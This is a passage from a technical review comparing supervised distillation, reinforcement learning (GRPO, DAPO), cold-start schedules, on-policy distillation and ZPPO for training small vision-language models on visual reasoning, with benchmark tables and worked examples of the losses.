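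Two further results from this experiment give reason for caution about small differences in accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one kind of supervised training with three random seeds, accuracy ranged from 71.3% to 73.2%. This 1.9-point range is as large as most of the gaps between supervised training and GRPO in Yu and colleagues' table. The most accurate version of the four-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% after training on answers with no reasoning. It still scored 50.4% with both the figure and its caption removed, so it had partly learned to pick likely options without using either.

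### Is the comparison fair?

Only supervised distillation gives the student a stronger model's derivations, so if it gives higher accuracy, the main reason may be the quality of the teacher. A developer with access to a strong teacher has no reason to exclude this advantage, but it makes the results hard to interpret as evidence about the learning methods themselves.

*No Labels, No Problem* (2025) compared the two methods without a stronger teacher, using high-reward outputs from its own reinforcement learning run for supervised training. Reinforcement learning scored higher on two spatial reasoning tests (44.0% vs. 38.3% and 69.5% vs. 64.5%) and about the same on counting. The model was Qwen3-8B, a text model that writes programs to call vision tools, so the result may not carry over to models that process images themselves.

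By contrast, *PRFT* reports that a student trained on its own correct traces scored 71.5%, the same as with DAPO and slightly higher than with GRPO. A student trained on the full traces of a much larger teacher scored 68.0%. A stronger teacher is therefore not always an advantage, particularly if it has trouble ending its traces.

The amount of training text is another source of unfairness. Hou and colleagues point out that matching the methods by question favors reinforcement learning, because their GRPO run sampled eight rollouts per question while supervised training had one trace. They then tried supervised training with about 39,000 traces, to match the number of correct rollouts, and with about 138,000, to match the total. Most of the 138,000 had wrong answers, yet with that many traces supervised training did as well as reinforcement learning or better in mathematics and general reasoning.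 In mathematics alone, one trace per question had nearly been enough to match reinforcement learning.

*DeReason* (2026) used the same problems for both methods, with traces from a model of only moderate ability. As the amount of data increased, supervised training overtook reinforcement learning in mathematics and in general science and engineering. The mathematics tests were text-only. For long reasoning about images, there is still no equally strict comparison that also controls for the teacher and the length limit.

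Supervised training usually takes less compute because, as *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes, it processes existing text without generating several rollouts for each question. In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, GRPO needed 30,000 questions × 2 passes × 10 rollouts, or about 600,000 new responses, while supervised training processed 50,000 existing traces three times. The difference is greater in the comparison of 2,000 examples with 20,000. If the batch size counts questions, GRPO generated about a million rollouts there, while supervised training made 20,000 passes over existing traces.

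These counts of responses don't measure time or energy. Chen and colleagues report using eight H100 GPUs, but not for how many hours. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) measured training efficiency, but on recognizing and locating objects rather than long reasoning. Supervised training on examples selected for difficulty was 4.9 times as efficient as GRPO on one task and 3.2 times as efficient on the other, including the time spent selecting the examples.

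Zhang and colleagues' training budgets were unusually favorable to supervised training. The supervised run made about 20,000 passes over traces, while DAPO had 6,144 rollouts and GRPO had 12,288, so longer reinforcement learning might have done better.

None of these counts includes the compute needed to generate the teacher's traces, such as running R1 on the VLAA-Thinking questions. A developer who has to produce new traces needs that compute before training begins, while one who downloads an existing dataset needs almost none.

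## Does supervised training before reinforcement learning help or hurt?

Supervised training before reinforcement learning can help or hurt, even with the same starting model. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding the supervised stage raised the final average score by 4.7 points in one study and lowered it by 3.7 in another. The two groups that trained the same four Qwen models also disagreed. One reported harm, and the other reported gains in seven of eight cases. Trace quality and the handling of long answers seem to explain more of the disagreement than model strength does.

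### What a cold start is for

One purpose of a cold start is to teach the response format, because a program can only reward an answer it can find. *OpenVLThinker* rewarded only correct answers during reinforcement learning, because its supervised stage had already taught the model to put its reasoning and answer in marked sections.

A cold start can also make correct rollouts more common, so there are fewer questions on which every rollout fails and the model learns nothing. With eight rollouts per question, raising the success rate from 5% to 20% cuts the chance that all eight fail from about 66% to 17%. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey, describes the cold start as scaffolding that brings a model to the point where reinforcement learning can work.

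The third purpose is to introduce reflection. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that appears in at least some rollouts, so it cannot strengthen the habit of rechecking a diagram in a model that never does so. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning*, argue that a vision-language model's initial abilities restrict which behaviors appear in its rollouts. The published version of *OpenVLThinker* reports that its base model rarely showed reasoning behaviors at first and that supervised training brought them out.

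But supervised training can also narrow the range of solutions the model tries. A model that has learned one style of solution may write similar rollouts for a problem, and these tend to succeed or fail together. GRPO then has less to learn from, because it relies on differences in reward between rollouts. The model may also copy long-winded reasoning, and a rollout that reaches the token limit before its answer earns no reward for the answer, however good its reasoning was.

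### The "synergy dilemma"

*The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, mostly by researchers at Huawei, tests five ways of combining supervised training with reinforcement learning. All the runs use Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the same 34,000 visual questions from MM-Eureka. To get reasoning traces, the researchers first trained a Qwen2.5-VL model on 1,000 text problems with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They then had that model answer each visual question eight times and kept the shortest correct response.

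The models could write up to 24,000 tokens in testing, so unfinished answers should affect the scores much less here than in the earlier study that capped responses at 800 tokens. Each score is an average of four runs.

| Training | Average | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMStar | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 66.4 | 42.3 | 26.1 | 63.2 | 53.5 |
| Supervised | 51.4 | 65.6 | 47.2 | 29.7 | 60.8 | 53.6 |
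| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 55.1 | 72.6 | 52.1 | 29.0 | 66.5 | 55.1 |
| Two-stage | 51.4 | 66.6 | 47.1 | 29.3 | 60.9 | 53.0 |
| Interleaved | 53.6 | 71.8 | 48.7 | 29.2 | 64.3 | 54.1 |
| Progressive | 54.9 | 72.4 | 51.0 | 29.8 | 65.9 | 55.5 |
| Data mixing | 54.0 | 72.0 | 51.2 | 29.2 | 62.7 | 55.1 |
| Model merging | 54.3 | 71.8 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 66.2 | 53.7 |

Supervised training helped on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. The test questions were divided into five levels by how often the untrained model solved each one in 16 attempts. Supervised training lowered accuracy on the easiest level, where the untrained model had solved each question at least 12 times. Its effect became positive as the questions got harder, and on the hardest one or two levels, depending on the benchmark, it raised accuracy more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning gave steadier gains across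 all the levels.

The supervised model's responses were also more than ten times as long, on average, as those of the untrained model or the one trained with reinforcement learning alone. On MathVision it used the word "wait" 249,091 times, while the other two models never used it. Reinforcement learning alone therefore produced no visible habit of stopping to reconsider, yet it gave higher accuracy than supervised training on four of the five benchmarks. Supervised training was ahead only on MathVision, by 0.7 points, which is within chance for a test of 3,040 problems. The case for supervised training on hard questions therefore depends on the results by difficulty level.

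Two-stage training, the usual cold start in which supervised training precedes reinforcement learning, did worst. After four supervised passes over the traces, GRPO did not improve the model's average score. With a limit of 4,000 tokens per rollout, the share of rollouts that hit the limit jumped to 20% early on and training crashed, so the researchers had to raise the limit to 16,000. Cutting the supervised stage to a single pass did not fix the problem.

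Interleaved training applies the supervised and reinforcement learning losses in the same run. The supervised loss was used only for questions on which every rollout failed, because applying it to every question made it dominate the training and lengthened the responses. The resulting scores fell between those of the two methods on every benchmark.

Progressive training starts the same way but gradually reduces the imitation. On questions the model always fails, it first imitates a full trace, later only the beginning of one, and eventually nothing. The model completes the partial traces itself, and reinforcement learning applies only to the part it wrote. Progressive training scored within 0.2 points of reinforcement learning alone, which is effectively a tie.

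For data mixing, the researchers collected about 230,000 correct responses from the model trained with reinforcement learning, added long traces for the questions it never solved, and ran a new round of supervised training on the mixture. The resulting model stayed fairly brief on four benchmarks. But on MMStar, the general visual test, its responses averaged 1,999 tokens instead of 187, and it scored 3.8 points lower than the model trained with reinforcement learning. It may have learned when to be brief on mathematics but not on unfamiliar kinds of question.

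Model merging needs no further training. The best merged model was a weighted average of the two models' weights, with 25% from the supervised model and 75% from the other. Increasing the supervised share generally raised the MathVision score and lowered the other four.

None of the five combinations beat reinforcement learning alone on average, and the abstract of the version published in 2026 keeps that conclusion. But the two-stage run started with supervised training on the 34,000 visual traces, even though the 1,000 text traces from DeepSeek-R1 had given a higher average on their own (52.5, compared with 51.4).

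The reinforcement learning run was also well tuned. Its average fell to 52.9 without the KL penalty and to 52.8 without the questions that the untrained model always solved. Those questions have zero advantage, but they still count in the KL penalty, which keeps the model from getting worse at them. In MM-Eureka, by contrast, the penalty slightly lowered the reward. Removing either the penalty or those questions would have cut reinforcement learning's lead over two-stage training from 3.7 points to about 1.5.

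### Recovering from a harmful cold start

OpenVLThinker and Vision-R1 both began with cold starts that made Qwen2.5-VL-7B worse, and both reported final scores above the original model's.

To create training traces for OpenVLThinker, a three-billion-parameter model described each image, and a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from the description. *OpenVLThinker* reports that training on the raw traces cut accuracy on MathVista from 68.5% to 48.4%. Dropping traces longer than 500 words gave 55.0%, and removing everything after phrases such as "But wait" except the final answer gave 62.5%. Some of the drop in accuracy may have come from unfinished responses, since the tests stopped the model at 2,048 tokens.

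The UCLA group then alternated between the two methods:

1. Supervised training on 25,000 of the shortened traces gave 62.5%.
2. GRPO on 5,000 harder questions raised this to 65.6%.
3. The improved model wrote new traces for 5,000 questions, this time from the images themselves. Training a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on them gave 66.1%.
4. A second round of GRPO gave 69.4%.
5. A third cycle, with 5,000 examples for each method, gave 70.2%.

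Each supervised stage restarts from the original model, so the next cycle trains on better traces without carrying over the earlier damage to the weights. The overall gain is still small, at 1.7 points on MathVista (17 of 1,000 questions), 1.1 on MathVerse and 1.3 on MathVision. *OpenMMReasoner* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenVLThinker below the original model on MathVista, at 65.3% compared with 69.2%. The first version of the OpenVLThinker paper has no run with reinforcement learning alone, so it shows that alternation can repair a bad cold start, but not that including a cold start is better than skipping it.

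Vision-R1 does include that run. Huang and colleagues used 200,000 traces for the cold start and about 10,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests (MathVista, MathVerse and MM-Math), and the lengths were measured on the training problems.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.6 |
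| GRPO alone | 1,285 | 50.7 |
| Cold start alone | 3,566 | 44.5 |
| Cold start, then GRPO with a 16,000-token limit | 3,107 | 47.7 |
| Cold start, then GRPO with a rising limit | 2,057 | 55.4 |

The cold start left the model three points worse off than GRPO alone when the limit was fixed, but almost five points better off when the limit rose during training. The researchers call training with a rising limit Progressive Thinking Suppression Training. The limit is 4,000 tokens per rollout in the first stage, so the model can only earn rewards with fairly short reasoning, and 8,000 in the second. (One passage of the paper gives 8,000 for both stages.) They planned a third stage at 16,000 tokens but left it out of the final model because it made the reasoning more complex without much improving accuracy.

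Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to suppressing wrong, overlong reasoning, but they also changed the number of rollouts. The model wrote 16 per question in the first stage and eight in the second, compared with four in the fixed-limit run. The planned schedule gives each question 64,000 tokens in every stage, so a lower limit per rollout allows more rollouts. If the model solves a question 20% of the time, four rollouts will all fail 41% of the time, while 16 will all fail only 3% of the time. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more groups with at least one success, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

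The Huawei team's runs suggest that a low token limit is not enough by itself to prevent collapse. Their two-stage runs used limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and still collapsed after about 100 steps. Vision-R1's first stage lasted 100 steps and used twice as many rollouts per question as the Huawei runs.

### Cold starts that help from the beginning

Another approach is to choose traces that improve the model before reinforcement learning starts. For ReVisual-R1, Chen and colleagues trained three- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on about 283,000 text-only traces, because they had found existing visual traces too easy. They report that careful text training alone was enough for the models to surpass many recent visual reasoning models.

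Reinforcement learning followed in two stages, first on 21,000 questions with images and then on 31,000 text problems. The first stage connects the reasoning to images. The researchers added the second because visual training can weaken a model's handling of text, and they report that this stage also improved visual reasoning. In both stages they discarded rollouts with advantages near zero and sampled those with larger advantages more often, much as VL-Rethinker does with its replay buffer.

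Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Open Vision Reasoner*, also put a very large text-only cold start before visual reinforcement learning. According to the comparison in OpenMMReasoner, Wei and Zhao's team used two million supervised examples and 300,000 reinforcement learning questions, and their model scored 72.1% on MathVista and 54.6% on MathVerse. Its reported MathVision score is 51.8%, about twice that of its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When Zhang and colleagues tested the model on a smaller subset of MathVision, it scored 38.2%, still well above the base model's 25.6%.

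OpenMMReasoner reports some of the clearest gains from both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues began with about 103,000 questions and had Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct, a much larger model that reads the images directly, answer each one repeatedly. For supervised training, they kept responses with verified answers and added mathematical traces, some of them text-only, for a total of 874,000 examples. They then used 74,000 examples for reinforcement learning.

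| Stage | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse | We-Math | MMMU | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.2 | 25.5 | 41.1 | 53.1 | 51.8 | 47.9 |
| After cold start | 74.8 | 36.6 | 57.7 | 67.2 | 54.4 | 46.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 79.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 79.0 | 57.8 | 50.0 |

The cold start helped most on the harder mathematics tests and slightly lowered the score on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the scores on all six tests. These results roughly match those of the Huawei study, except that here the gains from the two stages were additive.

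Sampling eight answers per question instead of one raised the supervised model's average on the first three benchmarks from 50.5 to 55.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the diversity of the answers, but the larger set also had about ten times as many examples (583,000 compared with 59,000), so quantity may explain part of it. Filtering the traces by difficulty lowered the average to 51.3, and removing very short ones lowered it to 54.2. OpenVLThinker needed heavy filtering, but its traces came from a text-only model working from captions.

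The table doesn't show what reinforcement learning would have achieved alone. VL-Rethinker offers a rough comparison, since it started from the same model as OpenMMReasoner and used no outside traces. Its own published scores on the first three benchmarks average 53.8, below the 56.4 that OpenMMReasoner reached after the cold start, but VL-Rethinker had only 39,000 training questions.

MMVistaReason, from October 2026, applies a similar method to newer models. Lin and colleagues started from the pre-trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. They removed every question that the ordinary 4B model solved in any of four attempts, then gave each remaining question to teachers with 9, 27 and 122 billion parameters in turn, stopping at the first correct answer. This produced 528,000 traces. Supervised training raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 66.6 to 70.8 for the 4B model and from 68.9 to 72.3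 for the 9B model.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects then added only 0.5 and 0.9 points, and the smaller model got worse on seven of the 15 benchmarks. The researchers did better by training two specialists from each supervised model. One trained on perception, counting and other everyday visual tasks, and the other on mathematics, science, logic and charts. At four billion parameters, the everyday specialist gained 3.0 points on its own group of tests but lost 0.6 on the other, while the analytical specialist gained 1.7 and lost 0.5. Combining the specialists through on-policy distillation produced averages of 72.8 and 74.4. A weak result from the reinforcement learning stage can therefore be due to the mixture of subjects rather than damage from the cold start.

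A recent base model may not need a cold start, since Vero gained 12.9 points by applying reinforcement learning directly to the same pre-trained Qwen3.5-9B. Vero used other benchmarks, on which the base model started lower, so its gain is not comparable with MMVistaReason's 5.5-point gain.

### Which conditions matter?

The next table compares the stages. MMVistaReason's rows show the ordinary mixed training, and the models in all the other rows start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. OpenVLThinker's scores are for MathVista, and OpenMMReasoner's are averages over MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse. Each project used its own tests, so scores can be compared only within a row.

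| Training | Supervised examples | RL questions | Before | After supervised stage | After RL | RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker, first cycle | 25,000 | 5,000 | 68.5 | 62.5 | 65.6 | – |
| OpenVLThinker, second cycle | 5,000 | 5,000 | 68.5 | 66.1 | 69.4 | – |
| Vision-R1, fixed limit | 200,000 | 10,000 | 49.6 | 44.5 | 47.7 | 50.7 |
| Vision-R1, rising limit | 200,000 | 10,000 | 49.6 | 44.5 | 55.4 | 50.7 |
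| Huawei, two-stage | 34,000 | 34,000 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 55.1 |
| OpenMMReasoner | 874,000 | 74,000 | 45.3 | 56.4 | 62.3 | – |
| MMVistaReason, 4 billion | 528,000 | 63,000 for both sizes | 66.6 | 70.8 | 71.3 | – |
| MMVistaReason, 9 billion | 528,000 | 63,000 for both sizes | 68.9 | 72.3 | 73.2 | – |

The strength of the base model can't explain the split, because the best and worst results in the table come from the same model. It probably still affects how much a model can gain from supervised training. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a cold start before DAPO added seven points for the weakest model and nothing for the strongest.

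The source of the traces has a clearer effect. The Huawei researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 1,000 text questions with traces from two teachers. DeepSeek-R1's traces raised the average from 50.3 to 52.5, while those from Gemini 2.0 Flash lowered it to 48.7. The contrast between OpenVLThinker's first cold start and OpenMMReasoner's also suggests that the teacher matters, since OpenVLThinker's teacher worked from a small model's captions and OpenMMReasoner's was a strong model with access to the images. But OpenMMReasoner also had far more data.

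The largest teacher is not necessarily the most suitable. When Lin and colleagues trained the nine-billion-parameter model only on the 124,000 traces from the 27-billion-parameter teacher, it scored 72.3, the same as with all 528,000. It scored 71.7 when trained on the 355,000 traces from a teacher of its own size. The four-billion-parameter model did best on the full set and scored a point lower on the 49,000 traces from the largest teacher. That subset was also the smallest and had the hardest questions, so the teacher may not be the reason for the lower score.

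A short supervised stage can still hurt performance. Limiting it to a single pass did not fix the Huawei two-stage run, and in Chen and colleagues' *SFT or RL?* a cold start of only 5,000 examples lowered the final scores. By contrast, the projects with the largest supervised sets in the table improved at both stages. The length of the individual traces looks more important. OpenVLThinker recovered 14 points by shortening them, and Vision-R1 gained nearly eight points by changing how reinforcement learning handled long answers.

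Accuracy just after the cold start is a useful but imperfect warning sign. Vision-R1 recovered from a five-point loss, while the Huawei model began reinforcement learning slightly ahead of the original and gained nothing. A run with reinforcement learning alone is a better check, but the two projects in the table that report one have conflicting results. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) supports Vision-R1's result, reporting that the two stages together beat either alone at both three and seven billion parameters.

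## Can a teacher correct the student's own reasoning instead?

On-policy distillation, in which the teacher gives feedback on every token of the student's own response, has improved small vision-language models in several experiments. It has worked best with a teacher that reliably finishes its solutions, or when added to reinforcement learning. With a teacher that often fails to finish, it has done clearly worse than supervised distillation.

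### How the feedback works

The student first samples a response to the image and question, as in reinforcement learning. The teacher then reads the image, the question and the student's text, and computes a probability for every possible next token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimizing

L = (1/n) Σₜ Σ_w p_S(w | v, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) log [ p_S(w | v, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / p_T(w | v, q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

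Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the student's response, w runs over the whole vocabulary, and p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The inner sum is the reverse KL divergence at one position, which is zero when the two models agree. It is called "reverse" because it uses the student's probabilities as the weights, while the forward version uses the teacher's.

Take the earlier triangle, in which AB and AC are equal, and suppose the student has written "The equal sides are AB and". It gives "AC" a probability of 0.3 and "BC" 0.7, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If each name is one token, the divergence is

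0.3 × log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.1) ≈ −0.33 + 1.36 = 1.03

If training moved the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence would fall to 0.04.

Comparing the full vocabulary at every position takes a lot of memory, so many projects use only the token the student wrote. That token's credit is log(p_T/p_S), which is −1.95 for "BC" and +1.10 for "AC". *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes these values as a dense reward. They work much like the advantages in GRPO, except that each token has its own value.

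| Method | Who writes the text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised distillation | Teacher | On every token |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | One reward per response |
| On-policy distillation | Student | On every token |

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out that a reward for the final answer doesn't show the model where it went wrong. In the triangle example, the teacher's feedback would be strongly negative at "BC". On-policy distillation also avoids the exposure bias of supervised training, because the student trains on its own text, including its mistakes.

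But the loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so it trains the student to match the teacher even where the teacher is wrong. The teacher's probabilities also depend on what the student has already written. Once the student has written "BC", the teacher may continue as if AB and BC were equal and leave the later tokens uncorrected.

A student can outperform its teacher. In a text-only experiment in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), students overtook a teacher of the same size on school mathematics problems. But developers mostly use the method to make small models with less compute. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), distilling the smaller text models in supervised and on-policy stages took a tenth of the GPU hours of the full training process. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two stages for a model that also processes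 images and sound.

### A reliable teacher and an unreliable one

In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (October 2026), Yang, Yan and colleagues compared on-policy and supervised distillation on the same questions. The student was Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct and the teacher was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They trained only the language model and froze the encoder and connector. For supervised training, they kept the teacher's solutions with correct answers. They tried four different numbers of training questions and trained four models with different random seeds for each number.

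The teacher was much more reliable on ChartQA than on Geometry3K. On ChartQA it answered 84% of the test questions correctly and finished 99% of its solutions. On Geometry3K it answered 57% correctly and left 22% of its solutions unfinished at the limit of 1,536 tokens. The table gives the students' average accuracy on 500 test questions per task.

| Training questions | ChartQA, supervised | ChartQA, on-policy | Geometry3K, supervised | Geometry3K, on-policy |
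|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 66.8 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| 100 | 79.3 | 81.1 | 42.3 | 40.4 |
| 300 | 79.9 | 82.6 | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| 900 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 48.1 | 40.2 |
| All (3,000 or 2,101) | 84.0 | 82.5 | 47.8 | 41.1 |

On ChartQA, on-policy distillation with 300 questions came within 1.4 points of supervised training with 3,000. When both methods used 300 questions, distillation led by 2.7 points, but the lead varied from 0.6 to 5.8 points across seeds. Part of the lead came from training the supervised model for too long. Every supervised run had 302 steps, or about 20 passes over the smaller dataset. Among shorter runs, 38 steps worked best and cut the lead to 1.1 points, which could be chance. The researchers chose that length using the test questions, which slightly favors supervised training.

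The on-policy results hardly improved with more data, probably because the amount of training was fixed. Each run generated 2,400 rollouts, enough for 24 passes over 100 questions but less than one pass over 3,000. The experiment therefore doesn't show that on-policy distillation stops benefiting from data.

Some of the gain on ChartQA came from how the student ended its responses. During the first ten training steps, the line with the final answer accounted for more than its share of the disagreement between the student and teacher. By the end of training, it accounted for only about a quarter of its share. Disagreement about numbers was below its share throughout, but even when the models agreed on a number, both may have misread the chart.

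On Geometry3K, on-policy distillation trailed supervised distillation by 7.9 accuracy points at 900 problems, mostly because the on-policy students finished only 63% of their responses, compared with 76% for the supervised students. Problems that only one of the two finished accounted for 6.6 of the 7.9 points. Raising the token limit to 4,096 widened the gap to 10.8 points, because the supervised students then finished 90% of their responses and the on-policy students only 66%.

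The clearest sign that the training itself caused the unfinished responses comes from a run that began with a supervised student. After 150 steps of on-policy distillation, the share of responses it finished fell from 76% to 62%, and its accuracy fell by 5.9 points. Most of the drop in finished responses happened within the first 40 steps.

Yang and colleagues suspect that the teacher's feedback is poor exactly where the student needs it. They had the teacher continue from the first 256 tokens of responses that the on-policy student had failed to finish. The teacher finished 34% of them, compared with 90% when it continued responses that the student had finished. When it continued the unfinished responses from the point where the student ran out of tokens, with 512 more allowed, it finished only 3%. At every position in the unfinished responses, the teacher gave ending the response a probability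 below 0.001, so a student that matched those probabilities would not stop either. The unfinished responses were often to different, and probably harder, problems than the finished ones, so this doesn't prove that the teacher caused the failure.

Supervised training partly avoids the problem by discarding unfinished solutions. When the researchers trained on every teacher solution, finished or not, accuracy at 900 problems fell from 48.1% to 44.5%. Training on all the finished solutions, right or wrong, raised it to 47.3%. But the supervised students trained on unfiltered solutions were still about four points ahead of the on-policy ones, so the filter explains only around half of the gap.

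An equivalent filter for on-policy distillation, which applied the loss only to finished rollouts, made no real difference. Neither did using the forward KL divergence, sampling less randomly, or weighting all rollouts equally regardless of length. Instructing the teacher to finish barely changed how often it completed the untrained student's failed responses. Giving it the correct answer made it finish fewer of them, perhaps because contradictions then led it to start again.

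Reinforcement learning might have handled this better, since in the PRFT experiments it mainly taught the model to finish its responses. But Yang and colleagues did not include a run with it.

### Adding feedback to reinforcement learning

Both methods need rollouts from the student, so they can share the same ones. *VOLD* (Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid, 2025) combined the two methods, using the text-only model Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the student. All the training problems were text, and the image encoder stayed frozen.

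Training had two stages. The student first learned to imitate the teacher's traces on a large set of mathematics, coding and science problems. It then did 60 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems, with five rollouts per problem. Correct rollouts received only the ordinary reward. Wrong ones also received the teacher's token-by-token feedback, so the student could keep a correct solution that differed from what the teacher would have written. (The paper calls its loss a reverse KL divergence, but the printed formula has the teacher's distribution first.)

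The untrained student averaged 37.9 over eight visual benchmarks. The table lists its final average for each source of the traces it imitated in the first stage.

| Training | First stage with the teacher's traces | First stage with DeepSeek-R1's traces |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 33.7 | 37.0 |
| Then GRPO | 39.1 | 40.8 |
| Then GRPO with teacher feedback | 42.8 | 40.8 |

Feedback from Qwen3-8B added 3.7 points if the student had first learned to write like Qwen3-8B, and nothing if it had learned to write like DeepSeek-R1. Bousselham and colleagues conclude that the feedback helps only if the student's text resembles what the teacher would write. Students that had imitated the teacher for only 500 steps did not benefit from its feedback, which supports this conclusion. GRPO alone worked better after training on the R1 traces, probably because those traces had been filtered for correct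 answers. The full method beat the better of the two runs without feedback by 2.0 points, so the 3.7 somewhat overstates its value.

A text-only teacher cannot correct a misread diagram. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning*, used a teacher that sees the image and gave more weight to what the image contributes. In their method, Visual Gradient Steering, the teacher and the student each compute their probabilities with and without the image.

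In the triangle example, suppose the teacher gives "AC" and "BC" probabilities of 0.5 each without the image, and 0.9 and 0.1 with it. The image multiplies the first probability by 1.8 and the second by 0.2. The method applies the same factors to the student's probabilities without the image. If those are 0.4 and 0.6, the products are 0.72 and 0.12. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a target of 0.86 and 0.14. The student trains towards both this target and the teacher's ordinary probabilities, with twice the weight on the new target. A small extra term protects the student's language on the tokens that depend most on the image.

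The teacher was a Qwen3-VL-8B model that the researchers had trained with GRPO on 47,000 questions with images. It averaged 61.4 over seven benchmarks. The two-billion-parameter student had these results on the same benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen3-VL-2B | One answer per question | Average of 16 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | – |
| On-policy distillation | 43.7 | 45.1 |
| Steered distillation | 46.1 | 46.1 |
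| GRPO | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| GRPO with on-policy distillation | 45.4 | 45.2 |
| GRPO with steered distillation | 47.2 | 46.6 |

Ordinary on-policy distillation was slightly worse than GRPO, and adding it to GRPO made almost no difference. Steering helped in both settings. Its benefit over ordinary distillation shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.1 in the second column, which is less affected by luck in sampling. For a four-billion-parameter student, steering added about 1.5 points with one answer and 0.5 with sixteen. The large improvement over the untrained 2B model also needs some caution, because that model probably had trouble giving a usable answer. It scored 13% on VisualPuzzles, where guessing among four options would give 25%.

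One clear effect of adding distillation to GRPO was shorter responses. The 2B model's responses grew very long under GRPO alone, but teacher feedback kept them close to the teacher's average length.

### Putting the teacher's answer in the prompt

Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, keep the teacher but drop the imitation. Their method, ZPPO, gives the student extra help on questions that it gets right less than half the time. It builds up to two new prompts for such a question:

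1. One contains a correct solution from the teacher and a wrong one from the student, in random order and without saying which is which.
2. The other contains the student's wrong solutions and states that their answers are all wrong.

The student writes new rollouts for these prompts and receives the usual reward for a correct final answer. It is never trained to reproduce the teacher's text. The original question also returns in later batches until the student solves it at least half the time or newer questions push it out of the buffer.

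The researchers used a 27-billion-parameter teacher to train four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the two smallest models' average scores on 16 image, ten text and five video benchmarks. All the trained models used the same image questions and the same system for repeating hard ones.

| Training | 0.8B, images | 0.8B, text | 0.8B, video | 2B, images | 2B, text | 2B, video |
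|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 25.2 | 48.3 | 56.8 | 45.3 | 60.6 |
| Supervised distillation | 41.5 | 22.5 | 45.0 | 57.3 | 43.1 | 58.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 42.3 | 23.2 | 45.8 | 58.0 | 43.8 | 59.2 |
| GRPO | 45.5 | 28.7 | 50.5 | 59.2 | 47.4 | 61.9 |
| ZPPO | 50.3 | 33.1 | 52.9 | 62.0 | 50.4 | 63.2 |

On-policy distillation beat supervised distillation in every column, but GRPO beat both. Both kinds of distillation lowered the text and video scores. ZPPO had the best average at all four student sizes, although its gain on images over the untrained model fell from 9.3 points for the smallest student to 2.8 for the largest. GRPO still trailed ZPPO when given twice the rollouts or twice the training time.

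Showing the student a correct solution could teach it to copy. When the prompt contained only the correct solution, a judge model classified 87% of the 2B student's rollouts as copied, and the student ended up worse than with GRPO. With two unlabeled solutions, 14% of rollouts were classified as copied. ZPPO also helped with questions that the 2B student had failed in every rollout, from which it learns nothing under GRPO. The student later solved 28% of the repeated questions at least half the time without help, compared with 4% under GRPO. ZPPO can't provide a correct solution when the teacher also fails the question.

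### Which teachers suit which students?

A larger teacher is not reliably better. In the ChartQA experiment with 300 questions, replacing the 8B teacher with a 32B one changed the student's accuracy from 82.6% to 81.2%. In VOLD, an 8B teacher was better than a 4B one on most benchmarks, but a 14B teacher was not consistently better than the 8B one. ZPPO did benefit from larger teachers, perhaps because its students only read the teacher's solutions and don't have to match its probabilities.

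On-policy distillation can work on Geometry3K. Ko, Abdali and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, used the dataset to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL with a 32-billion-parameter teacher that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised the 3B student's accuracy on Geometry3K from 26.5% to 48.1% and the 7B student's from 39.8% to 51.8%. This teacher may have finished its solutions more often than the 8B teacher in Yang and colleagues' study, but the paper doesn't report how often it did.

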